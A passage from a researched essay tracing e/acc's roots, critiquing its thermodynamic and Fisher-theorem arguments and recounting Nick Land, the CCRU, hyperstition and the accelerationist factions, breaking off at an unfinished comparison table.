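More dissipation makes a state likelier only if the other three are equal, and for something as complex as a planet nobody can calculate them. The essay's comparison of Earth with Mercury shows how little dissipation settles. Mercury is smaller but closer to the Sun, so the two planets take in and give off roughly the same total amount of solar energy, and only one of them has life. On Earth, a tree and a patch of bare soil both end up turning sunlight into heat. (The essay may overstate this slightly, since a dark forest reflects less light than pale sand.)

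Beff's argument is weaker for the universe as a whole, because England's theory requires an external drive and, as far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe is driving it. The essay adds that the most effective way to produce entropy is to throw things into black holes. Dropping a stock of nutrients into any realistic black hole would create more entropy than letting bacteria grow on those nutrients for any number of generations. Nobody in e/acc recommends this, which suggests that they do not value entropy production for its own sake.

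Physicists have had mixed results with the hypothesis. England pointed to early experiments that seemed to fit. In one, 40 metal beads in oil under a strong voltage tended to settle into branching shapes that dissipated energy faster. In another, silver nanoparticles under a laser formed clumps whose optical response had shifted towards the laser's wavelength. *Fuel Cuts, Part 2*, from the environmental humanities programme PPEH, reports that he published two supporting results in 2017. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) extended the idea to a simple quantum system and found that its most organised state was indeed the one that had absorbed the most work and then dissipated the most heat. In *Quantum dissipative adaptation with cascaded photons*, Ganascini, Werlang and Valente (2023) extended this model to several pulses of light but still called the classical principle "hypothetical".

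Others were less persuaded. In *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, Baiesi and Maes (2017) argued that the quality of a life-supporting process cannot depend on dissipation alone. They noted that in some models of molecular motors, the tiny machines that move material inside cells, driving the motor harder makes it less efficient. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) reports that some people see no need for England's generalised second law because the usual accounting for open systems is already sufficient.

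Dissipative adaptation is therefore still an open hypothesis, with some support in particular models and materials. It falls far short of a law that determines that civilisations will expand, and none of these studies tested firms, states or markets.

### Fisher's theorem and the case against control

Beff turns from physics to biology for his political argument. He cites Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which he summarizes as the claim that average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. He bases his complaint that regulators suppress variety on this theorem.

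The arithmetic is easy to check. Take two groups of equal size, one growing at a rate of 1 and the other at 3. The mean rate is 2, and each group is 1 away from the mean, so the variance is 1. The faster group's share of the population then increases, and the mean starts to rise at a rate of exactly 1. But as the faster group takes over, the variance falls:

| Time | Share of faster group | Mean growth rate | Variance |
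|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 2.76 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.96 | 0.07 |

Selection reduces the variance it depends on, and improvement stops when none is left. Beff is right that adaptation needs variety, but on his own theorem, competition alone would tend to destroy it, so something else has to supply more. Mutation does this in nature. In an economy, the source might be new firms, or perhaps competition law that stops a winner from shutting them out, though relying on such law fits poorly with a case against regulators. In a footnote, Beff imagines an archipelago of "network states", the investor Balaji Srinivasan's term for online communities that acquire territory and govern themselves. He expects their competition for members and capital to end in "several viable models", but doesn't explain why several would survive rather than one.

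The theorem also has conditions that Beff leaves out. Offspring must inherit their parents' growth rate. The rates must stay fixed, so the environment cannot change and the groups cannot affect one another. In sexual species, only the variance that parents reliably pass on counts. Firms break nearly all of these conditions, since they imitate each other, merge, change their plans and lobby to change the rules. "Fitness" in the theorem means only growth, so a fraud that spreads quickly counts as fit.

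Variety is also less attractive when one failure can destroy everyone, because selection requires survivors. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 laboratories each run an independent 0.1% risk per year of causing a global catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe within a year is then about 63%. Verdon would reject the 0.1%, since he puts the danger near zero, but then his argument depends on that estimate rather than on Fisher's theorem. Swarthy had conceded in his sixth point that technology makes extinction easier.

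Beff's other objections to central control are stronger and do not depend on the theorem. He argues that planners usually foresee only the first one or two consequences of a rule. They never see the whole of a society, and information gets worse as it travels up a hierarchy. Even a state that watched everything would have to rely on models simple enough for people to understand. Corruption or mistakes at the top spread to everyone below.

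These are good reasons to distrust detailed economic planning, but weaker reasons to reject limited rules. A government could ban lead in petrol without a model of the whole economy, because it only needed to know that lead is poisonous. Engineers also use repeated measurement and correction to control systems that they cannot predict far ahead. Chaos is a problem for e/acc too, because if nobody can foresee how new rules will affect a complex civilisation, it is hard to see how Beff can know that releasing a powerful new technology into one will turn out well.

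### From "favoured" to "right"

Even if the physics were correct and the universe did favour larger, cleverer civilisations, it would not follow that anyone ought to help bring them about. The philosopher David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that statements about what is do not by themselves imply statements about what ought to be. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* gives the example of infant death, which was naturally common for most of history and which people were right to fight.

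Beff gets over this gap partly by changing his wording. Early in the notes, matter captures free energy and converts it "to more entropy". Later, in his discussion of the "will of the universe", civilisations convert free energy "to utility". Entropy is a physical quantity, but utility means usefulness to somebody, so Beff has introduced a value without a premise to support it. Swarthy is more open about his value, which he states in his first point.

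The founders' best reply is that resistance is futile or self-defeating. Swarthy and bayeslord argued that it is futile because nobody could stop technocapital. But advising people to accelerate is pointless if they have no choice. As the LessWrong essay points out, someone who falls out of an aeroplane does not decide whether to obey gravity. If people can choose whether to accelerate, the universe's tendency toward acceleration cannot be all that strong. Swarthy's ninth point is that humans have agency, which commits him to saying that they can choose, so he needs to give a reason for choosing to accelerate.

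Beff preferred the claim that resistance is self-defeating. In the notes, he argued that an adaptive system will outperform a static one over long enough periods, and that higher intelligence will spread because it is better at finding resources. He extended this to values in a Twitter thread on the is-ought objection. He admitted to deliberately confusing what is probable with what is right, but argued that selection brings the two together, because cultures whose values favour growth will outlast the others and people will end up with those cultures' values.

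This has some force, because a country that gives up a decisive technology while its rivals keep it may lose the power to protect what it values. But that is an argument about strategy and doesn't depend on thermodynamics. It also weakens if rivals can agree to slow down together. Beff's claim is doubtful as a theory of culture too, since the Amish reject much modern technology and are among the fastest-growing communities in the United States. Even if he were right about which values survive, their survival would not make them good, just as few people now think conquest is justified because many cultures have spread by it.

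Machines that feel nothing might win an unrestricted competition, and consciousness would then disappear. Beff answers that "zombie" intelligences would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" to conscious ones. He gives no argument for this beyond suggesting that consciousness comes with scale. The disadvantage is probably the most important unsupported claim in the notes, because without it a reader who shares swarthy's goal has no reason to trust the process Beff wants to accelerate.

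### New parts and inherited parts

Much of this predates May 2022. "Technocapital" and the idea of capitalism as an intelligence came from Land, and swarthy took "the light of consciousness" from Musk. The case against planners closely resembles the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central authority can gather the knowledge that prices carry, although the notes do not mention him. Beff's hope that minds will leave biology behind also has a long history, though he used it to distinguish e/acc from transhumanism.

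The physics was also borrowed, as was its extension to society. The chemist Ilya Prigogine won a Nobel Prize in 1977 for work on the structures that form when energy flows through matter. In *Dissipate to replicate*, a short article in Nature Physics, Buchanan (2015) observed that human societies have something like a metabolism and dissipate more energy as their economies grow. He thought this fitted England's picture "at least crudely", but left open whether a general principle lay behind it.

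Beff and bayeslord seem to have been the first to take the large step of treating that possibility as settled and using it as a reason not to regulate AI. Their vocabulary was also new. They describe governments as an engineer might describe a badly designed controller, using terms such as "hyperparameters", "partial observability" and "root nodes", whereas accelerationists in the 1990s had drawn on cyberpunk novels and French philosophy. In the notes, they also ask for "faith" in the process, a word that is out of place in an argument derived from physics but fits a movement that wanted to make its members less gloomy. Later supporters linked the programme to the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they command.

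## What did Nick Land and the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit argue in the 1990s?

Between 1992 and 1994, before the CCRU existed, Land worked out most of his view that capitalism is an artificial intelligence that assembles itself out of human material and then leaves people behind. The unit later gave him collaborators, a journal and a theory of how fiction might help bring about such a future.

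### How the CCRU began and ended

*Renegade Academia*, a feature the music journalist Simon Reynolds (2009) wrote in 1999 after visiting the unit, is the fullest early history. Warwick set up the CCRU for Sadie Plant, whom it hired in 1995 as a research fellow in social science. Plant had written a doctorate on the Situationists, a group of revolutionary artists and writers, and had taught cultural studies at Birmingham. She brought many of her students with her. Land, who already lectured in philosophy at Warwick, was her former partner and still a close friend.

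The university attached the unit to the philosophy department until it could operate independently. Plant resigned in March 1997, before the paperwork was complete, and Land directed the unit for its last official year. Andrew Benjamin, the department's director of graduate studies, told Reynolds that officially the CCRU "didn't ever exist", although an office about 50 metres from his had the unit's name on the door.

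CCRU members believed the department closed the unit because it found their work embarrassing. Benjamin blamed the unfinished procedure and thought the unit would have survived if Plant had stayed. Both accounts may be partly true. Warwick had expected something like internet studies, and one philosopher there challenged member Suzanne Livingston's doctoral work by asking "what's neurology got to do with capitalism?" Land's writing did not count as philosophy when the department assessed its publications, and he felt obliged to resign.

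The unit broke with the university in autumn 1997, when it held a conference called Virotechnics off campus in Wolverhampton. According to members, Land went there instead of attending a seminar where the university wanted him to explain the unit's research. He left his post in 1998. By then the group was working above a branch of The Body Shop in Leamington Spa, near the university. In *Communique One* (1998), a message to Reynolds, the CCRU claimed to have "no genealogy, geographical centre, biographical attribution, or institutional dependency".

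### The Virtual Futures conferences

Students organised the first two Virtual Futures conferences at Warwick, in 1994 and 1995, before the CCRU started, although Urbanomic, Land's publisher, credits the unit with the conferences. Land gave "Meltdown" at the 1994 conference. According to the New Yorker profile of him, he spoke at ten in the morning, when most of his audience were worn out from a rave the night before.

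The second conference drew 540 people, nearly twice as many as the first, as Durham (1995) reported in *Cyber seers*. Its official theme was the philosophy of Deleuze and Guattari, and the programme included a performance artist whose left arm jerked under 50-volt shocks. The CCRU ran the third in 1996 and mixed DJ sets with the talks. At a conference that year, Land lay on the floor and recited cut-up poetry to jungle, a fast British dance music built from chopped-up drum samples.

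At the 1995 conference, Durham met Alexander Chislenko, a Russian-born Extropian. People from both groups now claimed as ancestors of e/acc, Land's circle and the Extropians, were thus at the same event 27 years before the movement had a name. Nothing in Durham's report suggests that Chislenko and Land influenced each other, or even spoke.

The Mexican writer Manuel DeLanda lectured at the same event on flows of energy or lava that drive matter to organise itself. Durham noticed how much this resembled Prigogine's work on dissipative structures, which Land had already mentioned in a 1992 essay.

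### What the other members contributed

Plant supplied much of the group's view of markets. She followed the historian Fernand Braudel in treating capitalism as a mixture of two opposites, markets that grow from the bottom up and central control by states and large corporations. She liked street markets and distrusted corporations. In the mid-1980s she had supported the coal miners' strike against Margaret Thatcher's government, but she came to see Thatcher's privatisations as a real revolution, which had pushed young people into making their own music, fashion and art. She told Reynolds that human cultures flourish and die as species do.

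Mark Fisher, who later became a well-known left-wing critic of capitalism, was then one of the unit's fiercest opponents of the academic left. He dismissed the Marxist expectation that capitalism would collapse under its own contradictions, telling Reynolds, "Nothing ever died of contradictions!" He also rejected the idea that capitalism alienates people from an authentic self, because he doubted that such a self had ever existed. The unit's collective essay "Swarmachines" ended with the boast "alienated and loving it".

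Other members worked on particular subjects:

- Steve Goodman, who records as Kode9, wrote about jungle and made it.
- Livingston studied how flashing and flickering lights, as advertisers and rave promoters use them, might rewire perception.
- Anna Greenspan helped to develop "Gothic Materialism", the group's name for its interest in whatever blurs the line between living and inorganic matter.
- Kodwo Eshun, a music critic and associate member, called himself a "concept-engineer", meaning someone who uses the parts of a theory that work without worrying whether the whole is true.

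From 1997 they published their work in *Abstract Culture*, which came out in bundles of five essays called "swarms". "Meltdown" opened the first.

The unit later moved towards the occult. Members drew diagrams that combined the Kabbalah with H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, and credited their discoveries to an invented mentor, Professor Barker. Plant refused to join in the number mysticism and disliked finding herself "the sensible, conservative one". These interests make the CCRU an odd source of ideas for a movement of engineers, but the economic argument does not depend on them.

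### Deterritorialization

Land started from the work of Deleuze and Guattari, who used "deterritorialization" to mean the freeing of people, goods or desires from arrangements that held them in place. For example, a labourer whose family has worked one estate for generations might move to a city and sell his work to whoever pays best. Custom no longer fixes his job, home or choice of wife. Reterritorialization ties people down again, as when the same man takes on a mortgage and becomes a fervent nationalist. Deleuze and Guattari thought capitalism does both, breaking up old ties that get in the way of trade while propping up the family and the nation.

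The economist Samir Amin had advised poor countries to withdraw from the market. In *Anti-Oedipus*, Deleuze and Guattari asked whether to push the market further instead, borrowing Nietzsche's phrase "accelerate the process". They meant the process of freeing flows, which capitalism only partly completes.

Land began on the left. In a 1988 essay he described apartheid South Africa as a small model of the world economy, in which the rich use the labour of people they keep at a political distance. Maya B. Kronic (then publishing as Robin Mackay) and Ray Brassier explain this early position in their introduction to *Fanged Noumena*, a 2011 collection of Land's writings. Land thought that trade and migration could dissolve nations and races if they were released from the control of states and patriarchal families. He first expected a militant feminism to release them, but by 1993 he expected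 capitalism to do so unaided.

Guariento's *Introduzione al pensiero di Nick Land* (2017) divides Land's thought into three phases. "Machinic Desire" and "Meltdown" belong to the second, when Land drew mainly on Deleuze, Guattari and cyberpunk.

### The feedback argument

Land combined this philosophy with cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In a feedback loop, a system's output affects what the system does next. Negative feedback reduces a deviation, and positive feedback enlarges it.

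A room that is 8 degrees too warm shows the difference. If a thermostat halves the error every ten minutes, the room will be 4 degrees too warm, then 2, then 1. If somebody wires the thermostat backwards, so that extra warmth turns the heating up, the error might grow by half each time, to 12, 18 and 27 degrees. One formula covers both cases:

error after n steps = starting error × (1 + g)ⁿ

Here g is −0.5 for the working thermostat and +0.5 for the faulty one.

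Wiener valued negative feedback because it keeps systems stable. In *Cyberpositive*, an essay first presented in 1992, Plant and Land (1994) favoured positive feedback instead. They listed global warming, software viruses, migration and the decline of the nation state as symptoms of "an age of crackups and melt-downs". They celebrated markets for creating disorder that no authority can contain. Reynolds, who found the essay nihilistic, quoted its line that "everything cyberpositive is an enemy of mankind".

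Engineers can object that runaway processes do not last. The faulty thermostat will heat the room only until the boiler reaches full power or breaks. In his 1992 essay "Circuitries", Land quoted a textbook version of this objection and answered that it applies only to what he called short-range runaway. A stock-market bubble is an example, since prices rise because they have been rising and then crash. In long-range runaway, he argued, the process redesigns itself as it grows, and when it reaches a limit it turns into something else and continues.

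The distinction is reasonable. Life has kept going for billions of years by changing its form, and an economy that runs short of whale oil can switch to petroleum. But some of Land's examples are weak. He included Prigogine's dissipative structures, yet many of these settle into a steady pattern, such as the regular cells that form in a heated pan of oil. He also needed to show that capitalism is the long-range kind, but he only described it that way and offered no measurement that could have shown he was wrong.

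### "Machinic Desire" (1993)

In "Machinic Desire", published in the academic journal *Textual Practice*, Land sided with the replicants, or artificial humans, of the film *Blade Runner*. The paper opens with a scene in which a replicant shoots an examiner who tests people's emotional responses to find replicants.

Land then turned to Sigmund Freud, who described the nervous system as a device for keeping stimulation as low as possible, which makes it a kind of thermostat. But Freud also noticed that people return compulsively to painful experiences, as if they wanted more stimulation. Land read this compulsion as positive feedback, compared it to addiction, and thought money worked the same way. A financier trying to double $10 billion is hardly satisfying a personal need. On Land's account, the financier is a component in a process of expansion that would continue without him, and automated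 finance was already starting to replace such people.

Land borrowed an analogy from biology to explain what might replace humans. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had proposed that the first things on Earth to copy themselves were crystals in clay. In his account, carbon molecules formed on these crystals and helped them multiply, until the molecules could copy themselves without the clay. Land quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had used this story in his book *Mind Children* (1988) to suggest that a similar change was under way. In this analogy, people are the clay, and they build machines because machines are useful to them, until the machines can build their own successors.

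Cairns-Smith's proposal has never won general acceptance, and a single takeover billions of years ago would not show that another is coming. But the proposal does make Land's claim clearer. Ordinary buyers and sellers could produce the replacement by each pursuing their own interests, so Land did not need to suppose that any machine was plotting against people.

Land wrote that what people call the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself "entirely from its enemy's resources". In the same passage he named the process "the planetary technocapital singularity". The phrase that e/acc later adopted was in print before he gave "Meltdown" in May 1994.

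Taken literally, Land's invasion from the future means that a machine that does not yet exist is causing events now, and there is no evidence for that. A weaker reading, that present expectations about the future cause these events, is more plausible. Investors who expect profitable artificial intelligence in ten years will pay for research today, which makes it more likely. Land often wrote as though he meant the literal version, but his economic argument needs only the weaker one.

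### "Meltdown" (1994)

In *Meltdown*, Land applied the argument to modern history. He claimed that markets and ocean trade reinforced each other from the Renaissance on, and that each round of growth broke up more of the social order. States tried to regain control, but competition with one another drove them to develop the same technologies.

Land explained the displacement of people in fairly orthodox economic terms. Employers treat wages as a cost, so they buy machines to reduce them. The remaining workers have to fit themselves ever more closely to the machines. Owners are no freer, because they get rich only by maximizing profit, and by that standard their own luxuries are waste. Land therefore saw both workers and owners as a temporary inefficiency. "Man is something for it to overcome: a problem, drag," he wrote.

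The "it" is capital, which Land thought was becoming intelligent through the market before anyone built an intelligent machine. He distrusted the expert systems of the time, which followed rules that programmers had written in advance. He expected the breakthrough to come from "connectionist" AI, networks of simple units that learn, because nobody could predict what they would do. He guessed well, since today's leading AI models are neural networks. Land imagined governments responding with "Turing cops", a police force from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* that stops machines from becoming too clever.

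"Meltdown" also contains a forecast that readers can check. Land listed the dates at which history passes through successive thresholds: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The gaps between them are 256, 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years. Each is half the one before, so the whole series fits a formula:

date of threshold n = 2012 − 512/2ⁿ

All the thresholds fall before 2012, however many one adds. Kronic and Brassier confirm that Land expected the process to reach infinite density that year.

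The formula makes Land's claim much stronger than a claim about ordinary growth. Something that doubles every 50 years grows without limit, but its size on any date is finite. Growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if each doubling takes less time than the last. A process that redesigned itself could perhaps speed up this way for a while, since better machines might design their successors faster.

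2012 passed without a singularity. Land called his curve "logistic", but an ordinary logistic curve levels off, as growth in a limited environment usually does. He also seems to have calculated the dates by halving the intervals between them, rather than by studying what happened in 1756 or 1884. The dates were the most testable part of the theory, though he may have meant them partly as a provocation.

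### Shared sources with the transhumanists

Land read some of the same authors as the American transhumanists. Besides Moravec, he quoted Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea of building machines molecule by molecule. The Extropians admired both Moravec and Drexler. Drexler called molecular machinery the greatest technological breakthrough in history. Land objected that this description was misleading because history would not survive the breakthrough.

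Land adopted the futurists' forecasts without their optimism. Transhumanists hoped to keep and improve their identities, while Land expected the self to dissolve. Kronic and Brassier write that people in the 1990s "mistakenly associated" him with Extropian optimism. Someone in 2022 who believed that machines would succeed humanity could have got the idea from Land, from the Extropians or directly from Moravec.

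### Hyperstition

The CCRU's best-known idea grew out of the weaker reading of the "invasion from the future". If expectations shape events, a story about the future may help to produce it. *Science Fiction as Theory Fiction* quotes the unit's short definition of hyperstition, "fictions that make themselves real". Land gave a fuller account in the *Catacomic*, a text of 1995 from which the Orphan Drift Archive takes four characteristics. (Orphan Drift was an art collective that worked closely with the unit.) A hyperstition is:

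1. an "element of effective culture that makes itself real";
2. a "fictional quality functional as a time-travelling device";
3. a "coincidence intensifier";
4. a "call to the Old Ones".

The first is the basic idea. The second means that an imagined future affects the present, as if it had travelled back in time. The third probably refers to how believers start to notice events that fit the story, which strengthens their belief. The Old Ones are the ancient monsters in Lovecraft's fiction, so the fourth suggests that people who spread such a story may summon something they can't control.

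Land's example was cyberspace. Gibson popularised the word in *Neuromancer* in 1984, when few people had used a computer network. In a 2009 interview quoted in Pilled Texts' *How Belief Shapes the Market*, Land said that the fictional idea "contributed to the influx of investment" that soon made it real. The example fits the four characteristics reasonably well. Readers and investors took up a fictional place, treated it as the future and paid for the equipment. Each new network then looked like proof that Gibson had been right, and the result was larger than anyone had planned.

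The example also shows the limits of the idea. Engineers had connected computers over long distances since 1969, so the novel gave an existing technology a name and some glamour. Much of the idea is the familiar self-fulfilling prophecy, as when depositors cause a bank to fail by expecting it to. Hyperstitions are also easy to find by looking back at stories that came true and ignoring the rest. Land's own date of 2012 was a fiction about the future that did not come true.

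The CCRU sometimes went further and denied that fiction and reality are opposites. *lemurian time war by ccru*, a post on LessWrong, quotes a CCRU story in which reality is "composed of fictions", and remarks that the unit's ideas feel familiar to people around the Rationalist community. But if every reality is made of fictions, it is hard to say what distinguishes the fictions that come true. The more modest claim that stories change what people build is more useful.

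### Does Land turn a tendency into a destiny?

Judith Williamson, a cultural historian who had several public rows with the group, accused it of "inevitabilism". She told Reynolds that its exciting talk of flows let people off moral responsibility and ignored what human will had achieved through "huge acts of courage and altruism". Plant had written in her book *Zeros + Ones* (1997) that cultures are far too complex for their changes to be explained by anyone's efforts. But if cultures are too complex for anyone to trace why they changed, Land could not be confident that they would end in machine rule.

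Land wrote in "Machinic Desire" that capital is a tendency, and tendencies can meet resistance. Workers can organise, governments can tax or ban things, and rich societies can choose fewer or slower machines. Land treated all of these as delays. He might be right, but if every setback counts as a delay, no evidence could count against him. Kronic and Brassier, who admire his work, similarly complain that his later writing shows an "empirically unfalsifiable" faith in capitalism's power to innovate. They also ask why capitalism alone should escape the constraints he saw in every form of organisation, down to cells and rocks.

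Williamson also objected that the CCRU used terms from chaos theory as metaphors while denying that they were metaphors. Goodman answered that the same processes really do occur at every scale, from geology to culture. That is an empirical claim that would need evidence for each scale. A market and a heated fluid may both organise themselves, but people in a market can read a forecast and change their behaviour.

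### Did he misread Deleuze and Guattari?

Deleuze and Guattari wrote their famous passage as a series of questions and ended it with "we haven't seen anything yet". In "Machinic Desire", Land cut the passage into short phrases, dropped the question marks, and added his own demand for "ever more uninhibited marketization". He restored the question marks in 1994, when he quoted the passage at length in "Meltdown".

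Deleuze and Guattari thought that capitalism holds back the freedom it releases, so accelerating the process could mean going beyond capitalism. Land came to treat capitalism and that process as the same movement. Deleuze and Guattari later warned, in *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980), that breaking down the structures of life too suddenly could end in something like fascism, a warning that is hard to reconcile with "Meltdown".

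Land knew about the disagreement, however, and was revising Deleuze and Guattari on purpose, so "misreading" is probably the wrong word. Kronic and Brassier note that he considered the later book's caution a retreat from *Anti-Oedipus*. In "Circuitries" he accused Deleuze and Guattari of "preposterous humanism" for supposing that the rules of capitalism were more than cybernetics. The objection still matters for the origins of e/acc, because any ideas e/acc inherited from Deleuze and Guattari through Land came with an enthusiasm for markets that the two did not share.

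### Did he recommend it?

It is not obvious why any human should support capitalism if it is going to dispose of humanity. Land had also rejected the usual grounds for preferring one future to another. "We no longer judge at all, we function," he wrote in "Circuitries". He regarded morality, law and the individual self as parts of a security system that was failing anyway. Without them, he could say that the machine future was coming, but he had no standard for calling it better than the alternatives.

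His defenders answer that he never said it was better. In *Unknown Lands* (2025), Vincent Lê defends Land as someone who describes the process without recommending it. Land's texts give this some support. He wrote in "Meltdown" that contact with the future was "not remotely a question of hope, aspiration or prophecy", and in "Machinic Desire" he called it naive even to ask whether people want capitalism. On this reading, the third objection fails because predicting something does not mean approving of it.

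Other passages are harder to read as description alone. "Machinic revolution must therefore go in the opposite direction to socialistic regulation," Land wrote in "Machinic Desire", in a discussion of what a revolutionary programme should do. A charitable reader could take "must" as only a technical remark about which policy would speed the process up, but Kronic and Brassier, who knew the work well, describe his aim as taking part in the process to intensify it. Reynolds likewise found that the CCRU believed in applying pressure at chosen points to push capitalism towards chaos.

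Hyperstition, Land's idea that stories about the future can help to cause it, further weakens Lê's defence. A doctor's prediction usually doesn't change the disease, but by Land's own theory, publishing "Meltdown" was a way of accelerating what it described. He also wrote his stories about the future in a style meant to excite. Lê's defence works better for the final outcome, which Land made little effort to present as good for anyone, than for the politics that would lead to it.

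## How did Land's ideas reach e/acc, and what did it change?

Swarthy's founding post of May 2022 repeats two passages, 38 words in all, from an essay Land had published five years earlier. By 2022, a critic had named Land's ideas "accelerationism", left-wing bloggers had tried to use them against capitalism, and Land himself had moved to the far right. The founders of e/acc took the parts of this tradition that suited them and reversed some of the others.

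### A critic's word

Noys coined "accelerationism" as a criticism. Matt Southey, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on Land, explained in a 2026 episode of Manifold that writers date the word to either 2008 or 2010 because Noys used it first in a blog post and then in a book, *The Persistence of the Negative*. The book applied it to French theorists of the 1970s, including Deleuze, Guattari and Jean-François Lyotard, who hoped to get past capitalism by making it more extreme. According to Radical Philosophy's *A Marxist heresy?*, a review of the later literature, Lyotard thought capitalism would perish only "through excess" and notoriously claimed that nineteenth-century workers had enjoyed the exhaustion of factory labour.

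According to the New Yorker profile of Land, which Kritik Bakış reposted, Noys coined the word "accelerationism" to describe Land's vision of capitalism. This may be an oversimplification, since Lê (2026) points out in *The no-human future*, an Aeon essay, that Noys's 2010 book did not mention Land. Noys made the connection explicit four years later, in *Malign Velocities*.

Bloggers on the left were the first to call themselves accelerationists. Mattie Colquhoun, who joined the discussion later, recounts their history in *Cute/Acc's Postmodern Princedoms* on the blog Xenogothic. Two of them, Mark Fisher, once of the CCRU, and a younger writer named Alex Williams, were frustrated that the left had gained so little from the 2008 financial crash. They accepted Land's view that capitalism does not exist for people's benefit, but reasoned that if it was evolving beyond its need for humans, perhaps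 humans could evolve beyond their need for it. Williams warned readers not to embrace capital out of "naïve enthusiasm" or a hope that markets would deliver utopia, a warning that Colquhoun, quoting it years later, directs at e/acc.

According to Colquhoun, accelerationism began as a reply to Land. The founders of e/acc took many of their ideas from Land, though their name came from the people replying to him.

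### The left-wing manifesto

In 2013 Williams and Nick Srnicek published their "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics". They relied on Karl Marx's 1859 argument that a society's technology develops until its property relations become "fetters" on further progress. They argued that capitalism had once driven technology forward but was now holding it back, so the left should take over the machinery instead of destroying it. For example, a socialist government could distribute medicine with the same logistics software that a retailer uses to move goods for profit. Williams and Srnicek wanted existing infrastructure "repurposed towards common ends" and called it a springboard to postcapitalism. The introduction to *Speed Trials*, Fillip's interview with the pair, links their work to a broader complaint that local politics cannot solve global problems.

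The manifesto proposes to keep and reuse what capitalism had built. Fisher also denied that accelerationists wanted to speed everything up "willy-nilly" in the hope of a collapse. On Manifold, however, Southey describes the manifesto as a plan to press on with capitalism until its contradictions dissolve it. Many people understand left-accelerationism this way, but the description does not fit the text.

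Radical Philosophy's reviewer made a better objection, that Williams and Srnicek confused speeding up with steering. Most of what they proposed was steering, since they wanted society to choose its technologies collectively and direct them towards chosen ends. This is the kind of control that Beff calls impossible in his notes. Land had objected that acceleration was only an "instrumental sub-objective" for the left, a means to the progressive goals it already had. According to Xenogothic, Land developed right-accelerationism in response to their manifesto, so the division into left and right is much younger than his theory.

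### Land's neoreactionary turn

While the left was arguing over his early work, Land was writing for a different audience. In Shanghai he edited travel guides and wrote articles praising the war on terror. He came to admire Curtis Yarvin, an American blogger who called himself Mencius Moldbug and wanted to replace democracies with states run as companies. "The Dark Enlightenment" discusses Yarvin's writings. According to the New Yorker profile, Land saw democratic politics as a constant transfer of resources from productive people to unproductive ones. He compared it to a tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by grazing more animals on shared land until the grass is gone, and he expected democracy to ruin itself similarly.

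Land later explained his reasons to Lê, in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*. He thought libertarians understood how capitalism should work but had no way to bring it about, because ordinary property exists only by permission. A shopkeeper owns her shop as long as the government enforces her title, and the next government could take it away. Yarvin called this secondary property, in contrast to sovereign property, which an owner can defend without anyone's permission, as a state defends its territory.

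On this view, sovereign power in Western democracies rests with the universities, the media, the bureaucracy and non-governmental organisations, which Yarvin calls the "Cathedral", and this power is more harmful because nobody admits to having it. Yarvin proposed quantifying everyone's share of power and turning the state into a corporation with tradable stock.

This remedy seems only to move the problem. Shareholders in an ordinary company can sue a director who robs them because a court has authority over both parties. A sovereign corporation would be subject to no higher authority, so its shareholders would depend on the goodwill of whoever commanded its soldiers.

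Almost none of this appears in e/acc's founding texts. Swarthy and Beff did not attack democracy as such, and they left out what Colquhoun calls Land's "penchant for race science". The nearest overlap is Beff's archipelago of competing network states. Land told Lê that capitalism first escaped control in northern Italy because the rival city-states could not agree on how to contain it, and a military engineer could always take his designs to another city. But Beff took the idea of network states from Srinivasan, and many libertarians who have never read Land like competing jurisdictions.

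The two men are closer on regulation. Lê suggested that if capitalism is an artificial intelligence, then communism, fascism and social democracy are all AI-safety projects, since each tries to control that intelligence. Land agreed that AI safety and anti-capitalism are "at least strongly analogous". Beff relies on much the same analogy in his notes, where he uses a single argument against both economic planners and would-be regulators of AI. He cannot have taken it from this conversation, which happened after e/acc began, but it follows fairly easily from Land's belief in the 1990s that markets were already becoming intelligent. Beff's footnote shows that he knew of this belief.

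### The 2017 essay and the "/acc" factions

By 2017 left-accelerationism was fading, and Land wrote a short guide to the whole subject, *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*. Land argued that the time available to make decisions shrinks as events speed up. A parliament that needs three years to pass a law can govern a technology that changes every decade but will struggle with one that changes every six months. Public debate about acceleration therefore tends to start "just in time to be too late".

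Land again blamed the feedback loop between commerce and industry. He wrote that the loop has no purpose beyond its own growth and that mankind is "its temporary host, not its master". He dismissed the left-accelerationists by defining capital as whatever makes society accelerate. By that definition, a socialist programme that sped up technology would be capital. The argument is circular. Land could call a successful public laboratory "capital", but that would not show that technology needs private owners.

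He closed with the left, right and unconditional factions, which he abbreviated as "L/Acc", "R/Acc" and "U/Acc". The unconditional accelerationists, whom Land called "brilliant young thinkers", wanted no political programme. Their leading writer, Vincent Garton, thought that even asking what is to be done gave human agency too much importance. In a passage that Xenogothic quotes, he accused right-accelerationists of a "Yudkowskian concern with control" and too much interest in transhumanism. Accelerationists were thus already arguing over Yudkowsky's ideas years before e/acc took up the dispute.

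According to Know Your Meme, Twitter users sorted themselves into the same three camps. The name "e/acc" follows the pattern of a letter, a slash and "acc". Swarthy knew the scheme, because he corrected the "misconception" that e/acc was the same as right-accelerationism in his post. According to The New Atlantis, accelerationism became popular around 2017, the year of Land's essay.

The neo-Nazi sense of the word became notorious in March 2019, when the gunman who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, used it in his manifesto. Colquhoun remembers that online discussion among the philosophical accelerationists seemed to stop after that. Few of them were still around to explain their suffix to swarthy when he borrowed it three years later.

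### Swarthy's post beside Land's essay

The copied passages are runs of 16 and 22 words, so coincidence is out of the question. Comparing the rest of swarthy's post with the essay shows how selectively he used it:

| Swarthy, May 2022 | Land, 2017 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
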